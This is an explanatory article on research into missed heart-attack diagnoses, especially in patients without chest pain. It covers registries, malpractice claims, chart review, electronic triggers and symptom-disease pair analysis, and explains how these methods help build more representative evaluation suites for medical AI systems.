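# Using research on missed diagnoses to find the atypical cases that AI evaluations leave out

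## Heart attacks without the expected symptoms

Diagnostic error is the failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Researchers who study it trace patients whose disease a doctor missed, describe how those patients differed from the rest, and estimate how many there were. Their methods are also useful to people who test medical artificial intelligence (AI), because patients who puzzle doctors are easy to leave out of test cases. Heart attacks are a convenient example because they are common and dangerous to miss, and hospitals have recorded the symptoms of well over a million people who had one.

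A 78-year-old woman with diabetes might come to an emergency department short of breath and sweating, having vomited once and feeling generally unwell, but with no pain. A doctor might first suspect a chest infection or a stomach upset when she is having a heart attack. Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, found each of her symptoms among Brazilian patients whose heart attacks caused no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. They advise an electrocardiogram for people who have such symptoms without an explanation, especially older people.

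A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, is the death of heart muscle that has gone too long without enough blood, most often because a clot has formed on a fatty deposit in a coronary artery. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity from the skin. A change in the tracing called ST elevation generally means that an artery has closed and needs reopening at once. Troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026), in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, set out the current international criteria: a rise or fall in troponin with at least one value above a set limit, plus further evidence such as symptoms, new ECG changes or findings on a scan. They add that the ECG is often normal or inconclusive and that many patients lack the classical symptoms, so in a substantial share of cases the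 troponin test first suggests the diagnosis.

But a doctor has to order the blood test, and one who suspects a stomach upset may not. In *Misdiagnosis of acute myocardial infarction*, a review of 15 studies, Kwok, Bennett and colleagues give this as the likely reason doctors still miss heart attacks when good tests are available.

The woman's presentation consists of her symptoms, signs and test results, and the circumstances in which she first comes for care. It is atypical, meaning that it lacks the features doctors most often describe for her disease. If the doctor sends her home without recognising the heart attack, she becomes a missed case.

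An AI system that gives advice from a description of a patient can also miss a heart attack without the expected symptoms. Developers judge such a system with an evaluation suite, the full set of test cases, correct answers and scoring rules. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom a doctor or system flags as having it. A false alarm is a patient without the disease whom the doctor or system flags.

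The mix of cases in the suite affects the score. Suppose that a suite contains 100 heart attacks, 95 of them with chest pain, and that a system flags all 95 and none of the other five. Its sensitivity is 95%. Now let *p* be the share of heart attacks without chest pain, *S*₁ the system's sensitivity for patients with chest pain and *S*₀ its sensitivity for patients without. Then

overall sensitivity = (1 − *p*) × *S*₁ + *p* × *S*₀.

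With *p* at 35%, the same system has a sensitivity of 65%. Readers cannot tell from the headline score alone which of these situations applies. So when developers test an AI system on tidy cases, it matters which patients they leave out and how common those patients are outside the test.

### Heart attacks that emergency departments sent home

*Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope et al., 2000) provides a much-cited count of missed heart attacks at ten US hospitals. It covers 10,689 patients who came to emergency departments with chest pain or other symptoms suggesting acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart. About 17% had it, of whom 889 had a heart attack and 966 had unstable angina, in which the blood supply falls short but the muscle survives. Another 6% had stable angina, 21% had some other heart problem, and 55% had a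 problem unrelated to the heart.

The hospitals mistakenly sent home 19 of the 889 patients with heart attacks, or 2.1%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 1.1% to 3.1%. The hospitals also mistakenly sent home 22 of the 966 patients with unstable angina, or 2.3%, with an interval of 1.3% to 3.2%.

Pope and colleagues calculated odds ratios to find out what set these 41 people apart. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. For all patients with acute cardiac ischaemia, the odds ratio for going home was 6.7 for women under 55, 3.3 for patients with a normal or inconclusive ECG, 2.7 for patients whose main complaint was shortness of breath, and 2.2 for non-white patients. Among the heart attacks alone, the two characteristics that stood out were a normal or inconclusive ECG (7.7)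 and being non-white (4.5).

People often repeat the odds ratio of 6.7 without its confidence interval, which runs from 1.4 to 32.5. Younger women's odds of being sent home by mistake might have been 40% higher or more than thirty times higher. With only 41 missed patients to divide by sex, age, race, symptom and ECG, the estimate could hardly have been more precise. It is decent evidence that the hospitals were more likely to send younger women home, but very weak evidence of how much more likely. The estimate for deaths is also imprecise. After adjustment for risk, patients with heart attacks who went home died at 1.9 times the rate of those who stayed, but the interval of 0.7 to 5.2 includes no difference.

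A larger limitation is that the study included only patients whose symptoms already suggested a heart problem. The invented woman might have qualified because of her breathlessness. Someone whose complaint sounded like a stomach upset probably would not have, and if the hospital sent that person home, the 2.1% does not include that error. The rate of missed diagnoses among all patients with heart attacks could therefore be a good deal higher.

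The standards for diagnosis have also changed since 2000. Mills and colleagues report that when researchers later ran troponin tests on stored blood, a significant proportion of patients diagnosed with unstable angina turned out to have had heart attacks by newer standards. Some of the 966 patients with unstable angina would presumably be diagnosed with heart attacks today.

Kwok and colleagues report that most later studies put the miss rate at roughly 1% to 2%, though the full range in their review was 0% to 27%. They found no agreed definition of a missed heart attack. Many of the studies estimated misses from hospital records by counting people who came back with a heart attack soon after an emergency visit.

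### How often chest pain is absent

Counting the patients who were mistakenly sent home gives little idea of how common the difficult presentations are, so researchers have used registries, which collect the records of patients with a confirmed diagnosis. In *Prevalence, clinical characteristics, and mortality among patients with myocardial infarction* (2000), Canto, Shlipak and colleagues studied 434,877 people with confirmed heart attacks in a US national registry. A third had no chest pain when they arrived at hospital. These patients tended to be older, were more often female or non-white, and were more likely to have diabetes, earlier heart failure or a previous stroke. In hospital, 23.3% of them died, compared with 9.3% of patients with chest pain. After adjustment for other differences, their odds of death were still 2.21 times as high.

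A second analysis, *Association of age and sex with myocardial infarction symptom presentation* (Canto, Rogers and colleagues, 2012), covered the same registry over a longer period, 1994 to 2006, and tried to separate the effect of sex from that of age. Among its 1,143,513 patients, 42.0% of the women and 30.7% of the men had no chest pain, which makes women's odds of having none about 1.6 times men's. But the women were also older, with a mean age of 73.9 against 66.5 (I.M. Matters, *Different MI presentations between the sexes diminish with age, observational study finds*), and older people of either sex have chest pain less often. The difference between the sexes changes when patients are compared within age groups.

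| Age | Odds ratio for having no chest pain, women against men (95% interval) | Odds ratio for dying in hospital among patients without chest pain, women against men (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 1.30 (1.23–1.36) | 1.18 (1.00–1.39) |
| 45–54 | 1.26 (1.22–1.30) | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |
| 55–64 | 1.24 (1.21–1.27) | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) |
| 65–74 | 1.13 (1.11–1.15) | 0.91 (0.88–0.95) |
| 75 and over | 1.03 (1.02–1.04) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |

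After adjustment, the difference between the sexes is modest in younger patients and almost gone by age 75. Among patients without chest pain, women died more often than men at younger ages but less often at older ages. Even among the women under 45, almost a fifth reported no chest pain, according to UMEM's *age, gender, pain, and MI outcome*, a teaching note for emergency doctors.

The newest of those records are twenty years old, but more recent data also show that patients without chest pain get slower care and die more often. Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, looked at 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline about people diagnosed in hospital with a heart attack within 24 hours. In 24% of the calls, the call-taker recorded something other than chest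 pain as the main problem. An emergency ambulance went out for 40% of these patients, compared with 90% of those with chest pain. Within 30 days, 11% had died, compared with 3% of those with chest pain.

Møller and colleagues modelled what would have happened if every patient without chest pain had received an emergency ambulance and found no improvement in survival, so the missing ambulances may not explain the deaths. The patients without chest pain were older and had more lung disease, among other differences. In the model, giving aspirin on the way to all those who did travel by emergency ambulance reduced deaths by 5.3 percentage points. The researchers suspected that part of this effect came from other differences between patients who got aspirin and those who did not.

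Altstidl, Günes-Altan and colleagues (2025), in *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, found a similar pattern among 888 patients at a German hospital whose heart attacks had a visible cause in a coronary artery but did not produce ST elevation on the ECG. Of these patients, 81.0% had chest discomfort, 12.2% had breathlessness without chest discomfort, and 6.9% had only other symptoms. The median time from diagnosis to the start of an invasive examination of the arteries was about 5 hours for patients with chest discomfort, nearly 24 hours for those with breathlessness and 16 hours for the rest. In the same three groups, 10.6%, 29.6% and 27.9% of patients died, had circulatory collapse or needed mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimated that delay explained only about 8% of the higher rate among patients without chest discomfort, and even that estimate was uncertain.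 These patients seem to have been sicker to begin with.

In Brazil, Barros e Silva and colleagues found that 9.0% of patients without chest or upper abdominal pain died in hospital, compared with 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain. They did not adjust these figures for age or other illness. Among pain-free patients with ST elevation, the death rate was 29.4%, but their table lists only 17 such patients, five of whom died.

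### The patients whom registries never include

All of these percentages describe people who received a diagnosis. A heart attack registry includes only patients whose heart attack a hospital recognised, so it leaves out missed cases that nobody later corrects. If doctors miss heart attacks more often in patients without chest pain than in those with it, the registry will understate how common such patients are.

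If 400 of 1,000 hypothetical heart attacks occur without chest pain, and doctors diagnose 98% of the patients with pain but only 75% of those without, the registry will contain 588 patients with pain and 300 without. The share without pain will then appear to be 34% instead of the true 40%. If doctors also miss women without pain more often than men without pain, the registry will make the sexes look more alike than they are.

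Kwok and colleagues point out that most studies identify a missed heart attack by the patient's return to hospital, so they leave out people who go home and die there. They suggest this may be one reason the evidence on harm from missed heart attacks is so inconsistent. Only one study in their review adjusted its comparison of deaths, and it found no difference between missed and recognised cases at 30 days or one year. Because early treatment of heart attacks saves lives, that result is hard to believe unless some deaths were not counted.

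Other people survive a heart attack without learning that they had one. Mills and colleagues report that when researchers scan the hearts of the general population, about one in five people over the age of 70 shows signs of an earlier, unrecognised heart attack. Most of these heart attacks are small. Some people had no symptoms, but many remember some when asked. They had not thought the symptoms were serious, or had seen a doctor who did not make the diagnosis.

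Researchers then remove more patients to keep the data clean. The registry behind the 2012 analysis held 2,160,671 people, and only 53% of them remained after exclusions. The American College of Cardiology's *Association of Age and Sex With Myocardial Infarction Symptom Presentation* lists those excluded as transfers from other hospitals, patients for whom heart attack was a secondary diagnosis, and patients with no record of age, sex or symptoms. Altstidl and colleagues dropped 62 patients whose accounts of their symptoms were incomplete, 29 of them because they had needed resuscitation and others for reasons that included dementia and language barriers. Møller and colleagues left out nursing-home residents and people who were unconscious. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of symptoms, but a developer who draws test cases from the same data will get very few patients who cannot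 give a clear history, and such patients are among the hardest to diagnose.

It is less clear whether women in particular are missing from registries. Only 29% of the 5,023 patients in a Dutch registry were women. *Sex differences in the presentation and management of acute coronary syndrome patients* (Sivanesan, Gąsecka and colleagues, 2025) suggests misdiagnosis as one possible explanation, along with low awareness and a tendency to seek care later. Misdiagnosis may well contribute, but men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so the low percentage of women does not show how many the hospitals missed.

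### The dispute over women's symptoms

Researchers disagree about how far women's symptoms differ from men's. Brush, Krumholz and Greene (2020), in *Sex Differences in Symptom Phenotypes Among Patients With Acute Myocardial Infarction*, compared patients' whole combinations of symptoms and found substantially more variety among women than among men, both in structured interviews and in medical records. They attribute missed diagnoses in young women to this variety, because it means a doctor has seen fewer examples of each combination. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, a meta-analysis of 15 prospective studies, found that women with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina were 1.67 times as likely as men to have palpitations and 1.4 times as likely to have nausea and vomiting, but only 1.13 times as likely to have breathlessness. The women were about four years older on average, so age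 may explain part of these differences.

By contrast, Schmitz, Kirchberger and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in comorbidities and risk factors of patients*, report typical chest pain in 87.3% of men and 86.4% of women, a similarity they call remarkable. Their data come from a registry in Augsburg, in southern Germany, and cover 16,848 people with a first heart attack between 1985 and 2023. In *Presenting symptoms in men and women diagnosed with myocardial infarction*, typical symptoms were more common in women with heart attacks (77%) than in men (59%), although the study included only 90 such women.

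Part of the disagreement arises because some findings concern whether patients have chest pain and others concern what other symptoms they have. The VIRGO study recorded both in 2,985 patients aged 55 or under. According to NEJM Clinician, 87% of women and 90% of men had chest pain, pressure, tightness or discomfort, while 62% of women and 55% of men also had three or more other symptoms. So a young woman with a heart attack usually does have chest pain, but she may mention it after nausea, breathlessness and an ache between her shoulder blades. Augsburg's near-identical percentages for chest pain are therefore compatible with Brush and colleagues' finding of greater variety in symptoms.

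Age explains part of the much wider gap in the US registry, 42.0% against 30.7%. The Augsburg figures cover only people aged 25 to 74, with a mean age of 63 for women and 59 for men, so they leave out the age group in which chest pain is most often absent. *Frequencies and Trends of Myocardial Infarction Symptoms From the Years 1985-2019* (Wolfermann, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025) confirms that older patients in the Augsburg registry have typical chest pain less often. In its analysis, which includes repeat heart attacks, the share of patients with typical chest pain fell from 83.5% in 1985–1995 to 80.0% in 2006–2019, while the share with breathlessness rose from 43.8% to 48.4%. One explanation the paper offers is that troponin tests have become more sensitive and now detect small heart attacks with mild symptoms.

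A study that enrols people because of chest pain will find chest pain in nearly everybody, of either sex. The *Presenting symptoms* study enrolled patients who were being tested for a suspected heart attack, and 91% of the men and 92% of the women had chest pain. It also used separate troponin thresholds for the two sexes, which changed who counted as having had a heart attack. *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* covers 1,802 people with chest pain in Dutch urgent primary care and found few differences in how men and women described it. A European comparison of 34 characteristics of chest pain in 2,475 emergency patients also found no clinically important differences, but its reviewer in NEJM Clinician thought that serious flaws undermined the conclusion. None of these studies can reveal much about women who arrive without chest pain, because they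 include few such women.

Differences in how chest pain was defined cannot explain why the US registry has far more patients without it than Augsburg does. In Augsburg, typical chest pain means pain, pressure or tightness behind the breastbone that comes on suddenly and lasts more than 20 minutes. The US registry counted any chest discomfort and even pain in the arm, neck or jaw. This broader definition should have left fewer patients without chest pain.

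In the Brazilian study by Barros e Silva and colleagues, the percentage of patients without the expected symptoms depended heavily on the definition. Of the 3,501 patients, 39.7% lacked *typical* chest pain, but only 4.8% had no pain at all in the chest or upper abdomen. The second figure also depended on who assessed the patients. It was 3.2% for emergency physicians and 11.0% for cardiologists working by video or telephone. Specialist training may not fully explain this difference, because the cardiologists worked in a later period and wrote symptoms down as they heard them, whereas researchers extracted the emergency physicians' findings from old notes.

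A written record that doesn't mention chest pain doesn't prove the patient had none, because the doctor may have forgotten to ask. In *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management*, a study of discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan, software could find symptoms in only 3,339 of 5,358 summaries. The table compares the studies.

| Source | Patients | What counted as chest pain, and who recorded it | Women without it | Men without it |
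|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canto and colleagues (2012) | US hospitals, 1994–2006, mean age 74 (women) and 67 (men) | Any discomfort in the chest, or pain in the arm, neck or jaw; hospital records | 42.0% | 30.7% |
| *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* | One hospital in Pakistan, 2010–2018 | A mention in the discharge summary | 43.7% | 31.2% |
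| Møller and colleagues | Callers in Copenhagen, 2015–2018 | The single main problem that the call-taker chose | 31.1% | 20.5% |
| Altstidl and colleagues | One German hospital, 2018–2023, no ST elevation | Pain, pressure, tightness, heaviness or burning; first assessment | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| Schmitz and colleagues | Augsburg, 1985–2023, first heart attack, ages 25–74 | Typical chest pain; bedside interview | 13.6% | 12.7% |
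| NEJM Clinician, on VIRGO | Age 55 or under | Pain, pressure, tightness or discomfort; standardised interview | 13% | 10% |

The two studies that interviewed patients in a standard way have the lowest percentages of patients without chest pain and the smallest differences between the sexes. They also have the youngest patients, and these data can't separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of age. In every row, women are somewhat more likely than men to lack chest pain, but most women have it. For a developer, the uncertainty about the overall percentage is probably a bigger problem than the difference between the sexes. The imaginary system that recognises every heart attack with chest pain and no others would have a sensitivity of about 87% on the Augsburg patients and about 65% on the American ones.

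### Why cardiologists discourage the word "atypical"

The 2021 US guideline on chest pain recommends that doctors describe the pain as cardiac, possibly cardiac or noncardiac, rather than typical or atypical, according to the American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021). The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* calls "atypical" a misleading descriptor of chest pain. The guideline also counts pressure, tightness, heaviness or burning as chest pain, along with discomfort in the shoulder, arm, neck, jaw or upper abdomen.

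"Atypical chest pain" can mean pain from the heart that does not feel the way textbooks describe it, or pain that probably does not come from the heart. A doctor may write it in one sense and a colleague may read it in the other. Mills and colleagues discourage both "typical" and "atypical" because symptoms labelled atypical are more common among women being investigated for a heart attack, and the label may delay their diagnosis.

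How often doctors label women's chest pain atypical varies between clinics, and the difference from men can be small. In *GAP-CP*, a study of patients with chest pain, doctors classed the pain of 39.1% of the women as atypical. The classification was clearly but weakly associated with sex (0.075 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). A small difference can still do harm if doctors treat the label as a reason to stop investigating.

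"Atypical presentation" is still a useful term for someone assembling test cases, provided it describes a patient whose disease is already known. It then compares the patient with the usual description of the disease, without implying how likely the disease was beforehand. The word "atypical" should not appear in the test case itself, because a phrase like "atypical chest pain" gives the system a hint that a real patient would not give, and probably a misleading one.

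### Sex and age as stand-ins for presentation

Figures from Canto and colleagues in 2012 suggest that including enough women and older people in a test suite is a poor way to cover atypical presentations. Developers might try it because nearly every medical record lists sex and age, while symptoms often aren't recorded in a form that a computer can count. The study's percentages translate into roughly 202,000 women and 203,000 men without chest pain, and the counts are this close because the registry held more men. Searching only among women would therefore miss about half of the heart attacks without chest pain. Because 58% of the women did have chest pain, a developer could also add hundreds of women to a suite without adding a single case without chest pain.

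Age has a similar weakness. In the German hospital study, patients aged 80 and over had chest discomfort less often than younger ones (74.6% against 82.9%). But once Altstidl and colleagues accounted for diabetes, anaemia, an irregular heartbeat and several other characteristics together, age made no detectable difference. Anaemia roughly doubled the odds of having no chest discomfort, and diabetes raised them by about 70%. Being female still raised them by about 50%, though the interval ran from almost no increase to more than double. Older people may therefore lack chest discomfort partly because they more often have these other conditions, so an evaluation case with a healthy 80-year-old is a poor substitute for one with a 60-year-old who has diabetes and anaemia.

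A test needs to record the patient's sex and age as well as the presentation. Pope and colleagues found the raised odds for women under 55 after accounting for breathlessness and the ECG. The estimate is imprecise, but it leaves open the possibility that doctors respond differently to the same symptoms in a younger woman. An AI system could do so too, and only cases with the same presentation but a different sex or age can show whether it does.

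An evaluation suite therefore needs to record all three for every case. Developers can then divide the cases into strata, groups defined in advance and scored separately, such as heart attacks without chest pain in women under 55. A yes or no under "chest pain" isn't enough to describe presentation, because the figure for the same Brazilian patients is 39.7% or 4.8% depending on the definition. The record should list the symptoms, who wrote them down, and whether anyone asked about the symptoms that aren't listed.

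## Finding the cases that doctors missed

Heart attack registries include only patients whose heart attack somebody recognised, so an evaluator who wants more cases like the 78-year-old woman's has to look beyond them. A missed case usually comes to light later, when the family sues, a colleague files a report, a reviewer rereads the notes, or the patient comes back to hospital. Different events reveal different patients, so it helps to know whom each source leaves out before drawing test cases from it.

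### Malpractice claims and incident reports

Malpractice claims, in which patients or their families seek compensation for negligent care, are the easiest place to start. Insurers label the claims that involve a diagnosis and analyse them in detail, so the files can show which disease a doctor missed and where the assessment went wrong. Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, reviewed 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Much of their evidence on which diseases doctors miss comes from an analysis of 2,273 emergency department claims. Stroke accounted for the most deaths and severe disabilities in these claims, followed by heart attack.

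The review also gives an example of what claims leave out. Americans make nearly 5 million emergency visits a year for dizziness or vertigo, and probably more than a million of these patients have a benign inner-ear disorder. Earlier studies put the error rate for such disorders above 80%. In a more recent trial, emergency teams correctly diagnosed 9 of 68 patients, while a specialist working from a brief history and recordings of eye movements correctly diagnosed 50. Doctors therefore probably misdiagnose more than 800,000 inner-ear disorders a year, but these disorders don't appear on any top-ten list drawn from claims or incident reports.

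Fractures regularly top those lists. US emergency departments see about 2 million a year and probably miss about 1%, or 20,000. A missed fracture is easy to prove because anyone can look at the X-ray again. A patient whose dizziness went away has little to prove and little reason to sue.

Legal claims may be a poor guide to atypical heart attacks, even though people do sue over missed ones. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that emergency departments miss 17% of strokes and 1.5% of heart attacks. Because the two diseases are about equally common in the United States, missed strokes should outnumber missed heart attacks by roughly ten to one, but in the claims the ratio is only 1.5 to one. The reviewers speculate that doctors are now legally expected to catch nearly every heart attack, whereas a patient whose stroke looked like ordinary dizziness struggles to show that a competent doctor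 would have caught it. By the same reasoning, a family would seldom win a claim over a heart attack that nearly every doctor would have taken for a stomach upset. The families of older patients may also be less inclined to sue. Cancer is most common between 65 and 74, but claims over missed cancers peak among patients aged 51 to 60.

Incident reports, which staff file with their hospital or a national safety system, include more of the less serious errors than claims do. In a large UK collection, 72% of the reports with enough information on the outcome described mild or no harm, while nearly 60% of the US claims involved serious harm. The most common conditions rank in a fairly similar order in both sources, and Newman-Toker and colleagues treat this agreement as support for the lists. But both sources include only errors that somebody noticed, so they could easily have the same gaps, as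 they do for inner-ear disorders.

*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors don't always learn of their errors. Many also still see a diagnostic error as a sign of poor individual skill, which discourages them from reporting it. Reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports increased error reporting in one hospital service. Patients can also report errors now that US law gives them access to their records, though they and their doctors may disagree about what counts as an error.

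### Atypical symptoms and the dispute over the AHRQ review

The AHRQ review found that the strongest and most consistent predictors of diagnostic error were features of the case that made the disease harder to identify, most often nonspecific, mild, transient or "atypical" symptoms. Newman-Toker and colleagues give the example of stroke, where patients with dizziness or vertigo had 14 times the odds of a misdiagnosis compared with patients who had motor symptoms such as weakness. Doctors initially missed about 40% of the strokes in patients with dizziness or vertigo.

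News coverage concentrated on the review's overall estimates that US emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of patients, or 7.4 million a year, and that about 250,000 patients a year die as a result. The overall rates came from three studies in Canada, Spain and Switzerland with a total of 1,758 patients. Nine organisations of emergency physicians, led by the American College of Emergency Physicians, called the conclusions misleading in their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022).

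*Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (ACEP Now, 2023) describes the statistical complaint. The 0.2% death rate comes from a single death in one small study, and its uncertainty range is 0.005% to 1.1%, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The reviewers considered this range implausibly wide and published their own narrower range of 0.1% to 0.4%. Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic error at Baylor College of Medicine, complained of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking". Mark Graber, who had peer-reviewed the report, thought it was honest about its use of the few good studies available.

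In Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the reviewers reply that two other studies support a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. They also argue that their figure would make misdiagnosis responsible for 6.7% of deaths among emergency patients, in line with autopsy studies. That makes the estimate less arbitrary, but a national total based on one death still can't be precise, and the critics seem right that the headline figures went further than the data.

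The finding on atypical symptoms draws on 185 studies of the causes of error rather than on those three studies, although the 185 classified causes too differently for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate. So an evaluator can reasonably give atypical presentations extra attention without accepting any national figure.

### Reading medical records

Claims and reports cover only errors that someone has already noticed. To find others, trained clinicians read the records of patients whose disease a doctor may have missed, ideally using a standard form such as the Safer Dx Instrument. According to *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, the questions on the original form cover history-taking, the physical examination, and the ordering and interpretation of tests. Reviewers use these questions to decide whether anyone missed an opportunity to make a correct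 or timely diagnosis.

Khan and colleagues describe the Revised Safer Dx Instrument, which has 13 statements that a reviewer rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 guide the reviewer through the diagnostic process, and their ratings aren't added up to a score. The reviewer then uses the last statement to give an overall judgement on whether a diagnostic error occurred.

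Reviewing patients' charts reveals errors that would be unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, 52 of 347 patients (15%) had a diagnostic error, and only five of the 52 suffered major harm.

But not every missed case involves a missed opportunity. Suppose the 78-year-old woman had a normal ECG and a normal troponin result, went home with sensible advice, and had a clearly raised troponin the next day. A reviewer might decide that the first doctor missed no opportunity. If the heart attack had already begun, though, hers is still a missed case, and an evaluator should keep her record with a note that the evidence at the first visit may not have been enough for anyone to make the diagnosis.

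Chart review is slow and needs reviewers who are skilled at diagnosis. Reviewers also disagree, and knowing the outcome makes an error look more obvious than it was. For atypical cases, poor notes may be a worse problem. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, warn that the clinical details a reviewer needs are more often missing from charts where errors occurred. A doctor who suspected a stomach upset may have recorded the vomiting but not the breathlessness.

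### Searching records automatically

A large emergency department may see 100,000 patients a year, too many for experts to follow up every diagnosis, as *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* points out. Hospitals can narrow the search with electronic triggers (e-triggers), rules that a computer applies to health records to pick out patients worth a closer look.

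In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried two such rules on records from the US Veterans Affairs health system. One flagged patients with risk factors for stroke who came to an emergency department with dizziness or vertigo, went home, and were admitted to hospital within 30 days with a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). The other flagged patients with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature who went home and were admitted within 10 days. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of the flagged records and found a missed opportunity in 39 of 82 dizziness records (48%) and 31 of 104 abdominal pain records (30%). An evaluator who added flagged records to a test suite without this review would therefore include many patients whose first doctor had missed nothing.

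The researchers also trained machine-learning models to imitate the reviewers. When the models classed a record as a missed opportunity, the reviewers agreed 92% of the time for dizziness and 93% for abdominal pain. These figures include records used in training, so the models would probably do worse on new ones. The models also rejected three of the 39 true misses for dizziness and five of the 31 for abdominal pain. They are most likely to reject misses that don't resemble the others, so someone should read at least a sample of the rejected records.

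*A taxonomy of early diagnosis research to guide study design* notes that triggers are limited because whoever writes one has to know in advance what a missed case looks like. A rule for dizziness and stroke will not find a stroke that began with confusion. Narrow rules can also return few patients. Solomon (2024) reports in *Rules-Based Electronic Triggers Effectively ID Missed Opportunities in Diagnosis* that the trigger for high-risk stroke flagged 203 records in a study of 1,321 Veterans Affairs sites.

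*Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes a way to reduce false leads. Language models would extract diagnoses from the notes, and a second step would remove patients whose earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease. This would save reviewers time, but if the list of plausible symptoms is short, the second step will also remove many of the atypical cases that an evaluator wants.

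### Counting emergency visits before a heart attack

Liberman and Newman-Toker designed symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error (SPADE) to look for missed diagnoses without chart review. It uses large sets of hospital or insurance records that link each patient's visits over time. If a doctor sends a patient home with a harmless explanation for her symptoms and she enters hospital with a heart attack a week later, she may already have had a heart problem at the first visit. One such case doesn't prove that the doctor missed it, but if these visits are much more frequent before heart attacks than chance would produce, doctors have probably missed some of these cases.

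A look-back analysis starts with patients who have a confirmed disease and traces their earlier visits to find which symptoms doctors tend to misread. A look-forward analysis starts with patients who went home with one of those symptoms and counts how many later turn out to have the disease. Once an AI system is in use, developers can trace its users in both ways.

In *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department*, Sharp, Baecker and colleagues applied SPADE to heart attacks, using records from Kaiser Permanente in Southern California from 2009 to 2017. They searched the 30 days before 44,473 hospital admissions for heart attack and found 2,874 emergency visits that had ended with the patient going home.

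Some of these visits had nothing to do with the heart. Many people who have heart attacks are old and have other illnesses, so they go to emergency departments fairly often, and someone who sprains a wrist may have a heart attack three weeks later by coincidence. If the researchers had counted every earlier visit as a miss, they would have blamed the doctor who treated the wrist. So for each discharge diagnosis they compared the visits they observed with the visits they would expect anyway:

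excess visits = observed visits − expected visits.

The excess should be close to zero for sprained wrists. It was 9.8% for chest pain and 3.4% for breathlessness, the highest figures among diagnoses with a plausible link to a heart attack. Sharp and colleagues attributed 574 probable missed heart attacks to these two diagnoses, or 1.3% of the 44,473 admissions.

The two percentages don't obviously lead to 574. If they are shares of the 2,874 visits, the combined excess is about 380, or 0.9% of admissions. The 574 may include every visit with either diagnosis, even coincidental ones. Both figures are below the 2.1% that Pope and colleagues found by a different method.

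In the look-forward, Sharp and colleagues examined 325,088 discharges for chest pain or breathlessness and found 508 heart attack admissions within the next 30 days, or about 0.2% (one in 640). This is the chance that a patient who goes home with one of these symptoms will soon return with a heart attack. The 1.3% from the look-back has a different denominator, since it is the share of heart attack admissions that followed a probable miss. A developer who wants to compare an AI system's sensitivity with that of doctors needs something closer to the look-back figure. But subtracting 1.3% from 100% would overstate the doctors' sensitivity, because a look-back leaves out many missed patients.

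An excess could also arise because people who go to emergency departments are in worse health than others. Liberman and Newman-Toker therefore recommend also checking the rate of a disease that has no plausible link to the symptom. In one study, patients who went home from an emergency department with dizziness had a raised rate of stroke over the next 30 days but not of heart attack, whereas general ill health should have raised both.

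### Estimating the visits that would have happened anyway

The size of the excess depends on the estimate of expected visits, which researchers have made in different ways. Daniel Waxman and two colleagues studied people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over, who had entered hospital with a heart attack, a stroke or another cardiovascular emergency. To estimate expected visits, they counted how often the same patients had visited an emergency department during a period before the emergency could have begun, as UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed* explains.

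ACDIS's *Cardiovascular emergency diagnoses rarely missed on discharge, JAMA study says* gives the rest of the calculation. The researchers counted discharges in the 45 days before admission and added the excess to the denominator, so that it covered recognised and unrecognised emergencies together:

miss rate = excess discharges ÷ (admissions + excess discharges).

With 1,000 admissions, 60 earlier discharges and 35 expected ones, the excess is 25 and the miss rate is 25 ÷ 1,025, or 2.4%. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting health differences between people, but it can't fully account for patients whose health was already declining and who would have visited more often in the later period anyway.

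Researchers can also use other people as the comparison group. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) picked random dates for Medicare patients with a similar burden of illness and found that an emergency department had sent 1.2% of them home in the nine days before the chosen date.

Whichever comparison researchers use, the subtraction estimates how many cases were missed but doesn't identify the patients. If 60 people went home and 35 would have visited anyway, 25 were probably missed, but an evaluator who needs real patients for a test suite still has to read the charts of all 60 to find them.

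### Patients whom a look-back leaves out

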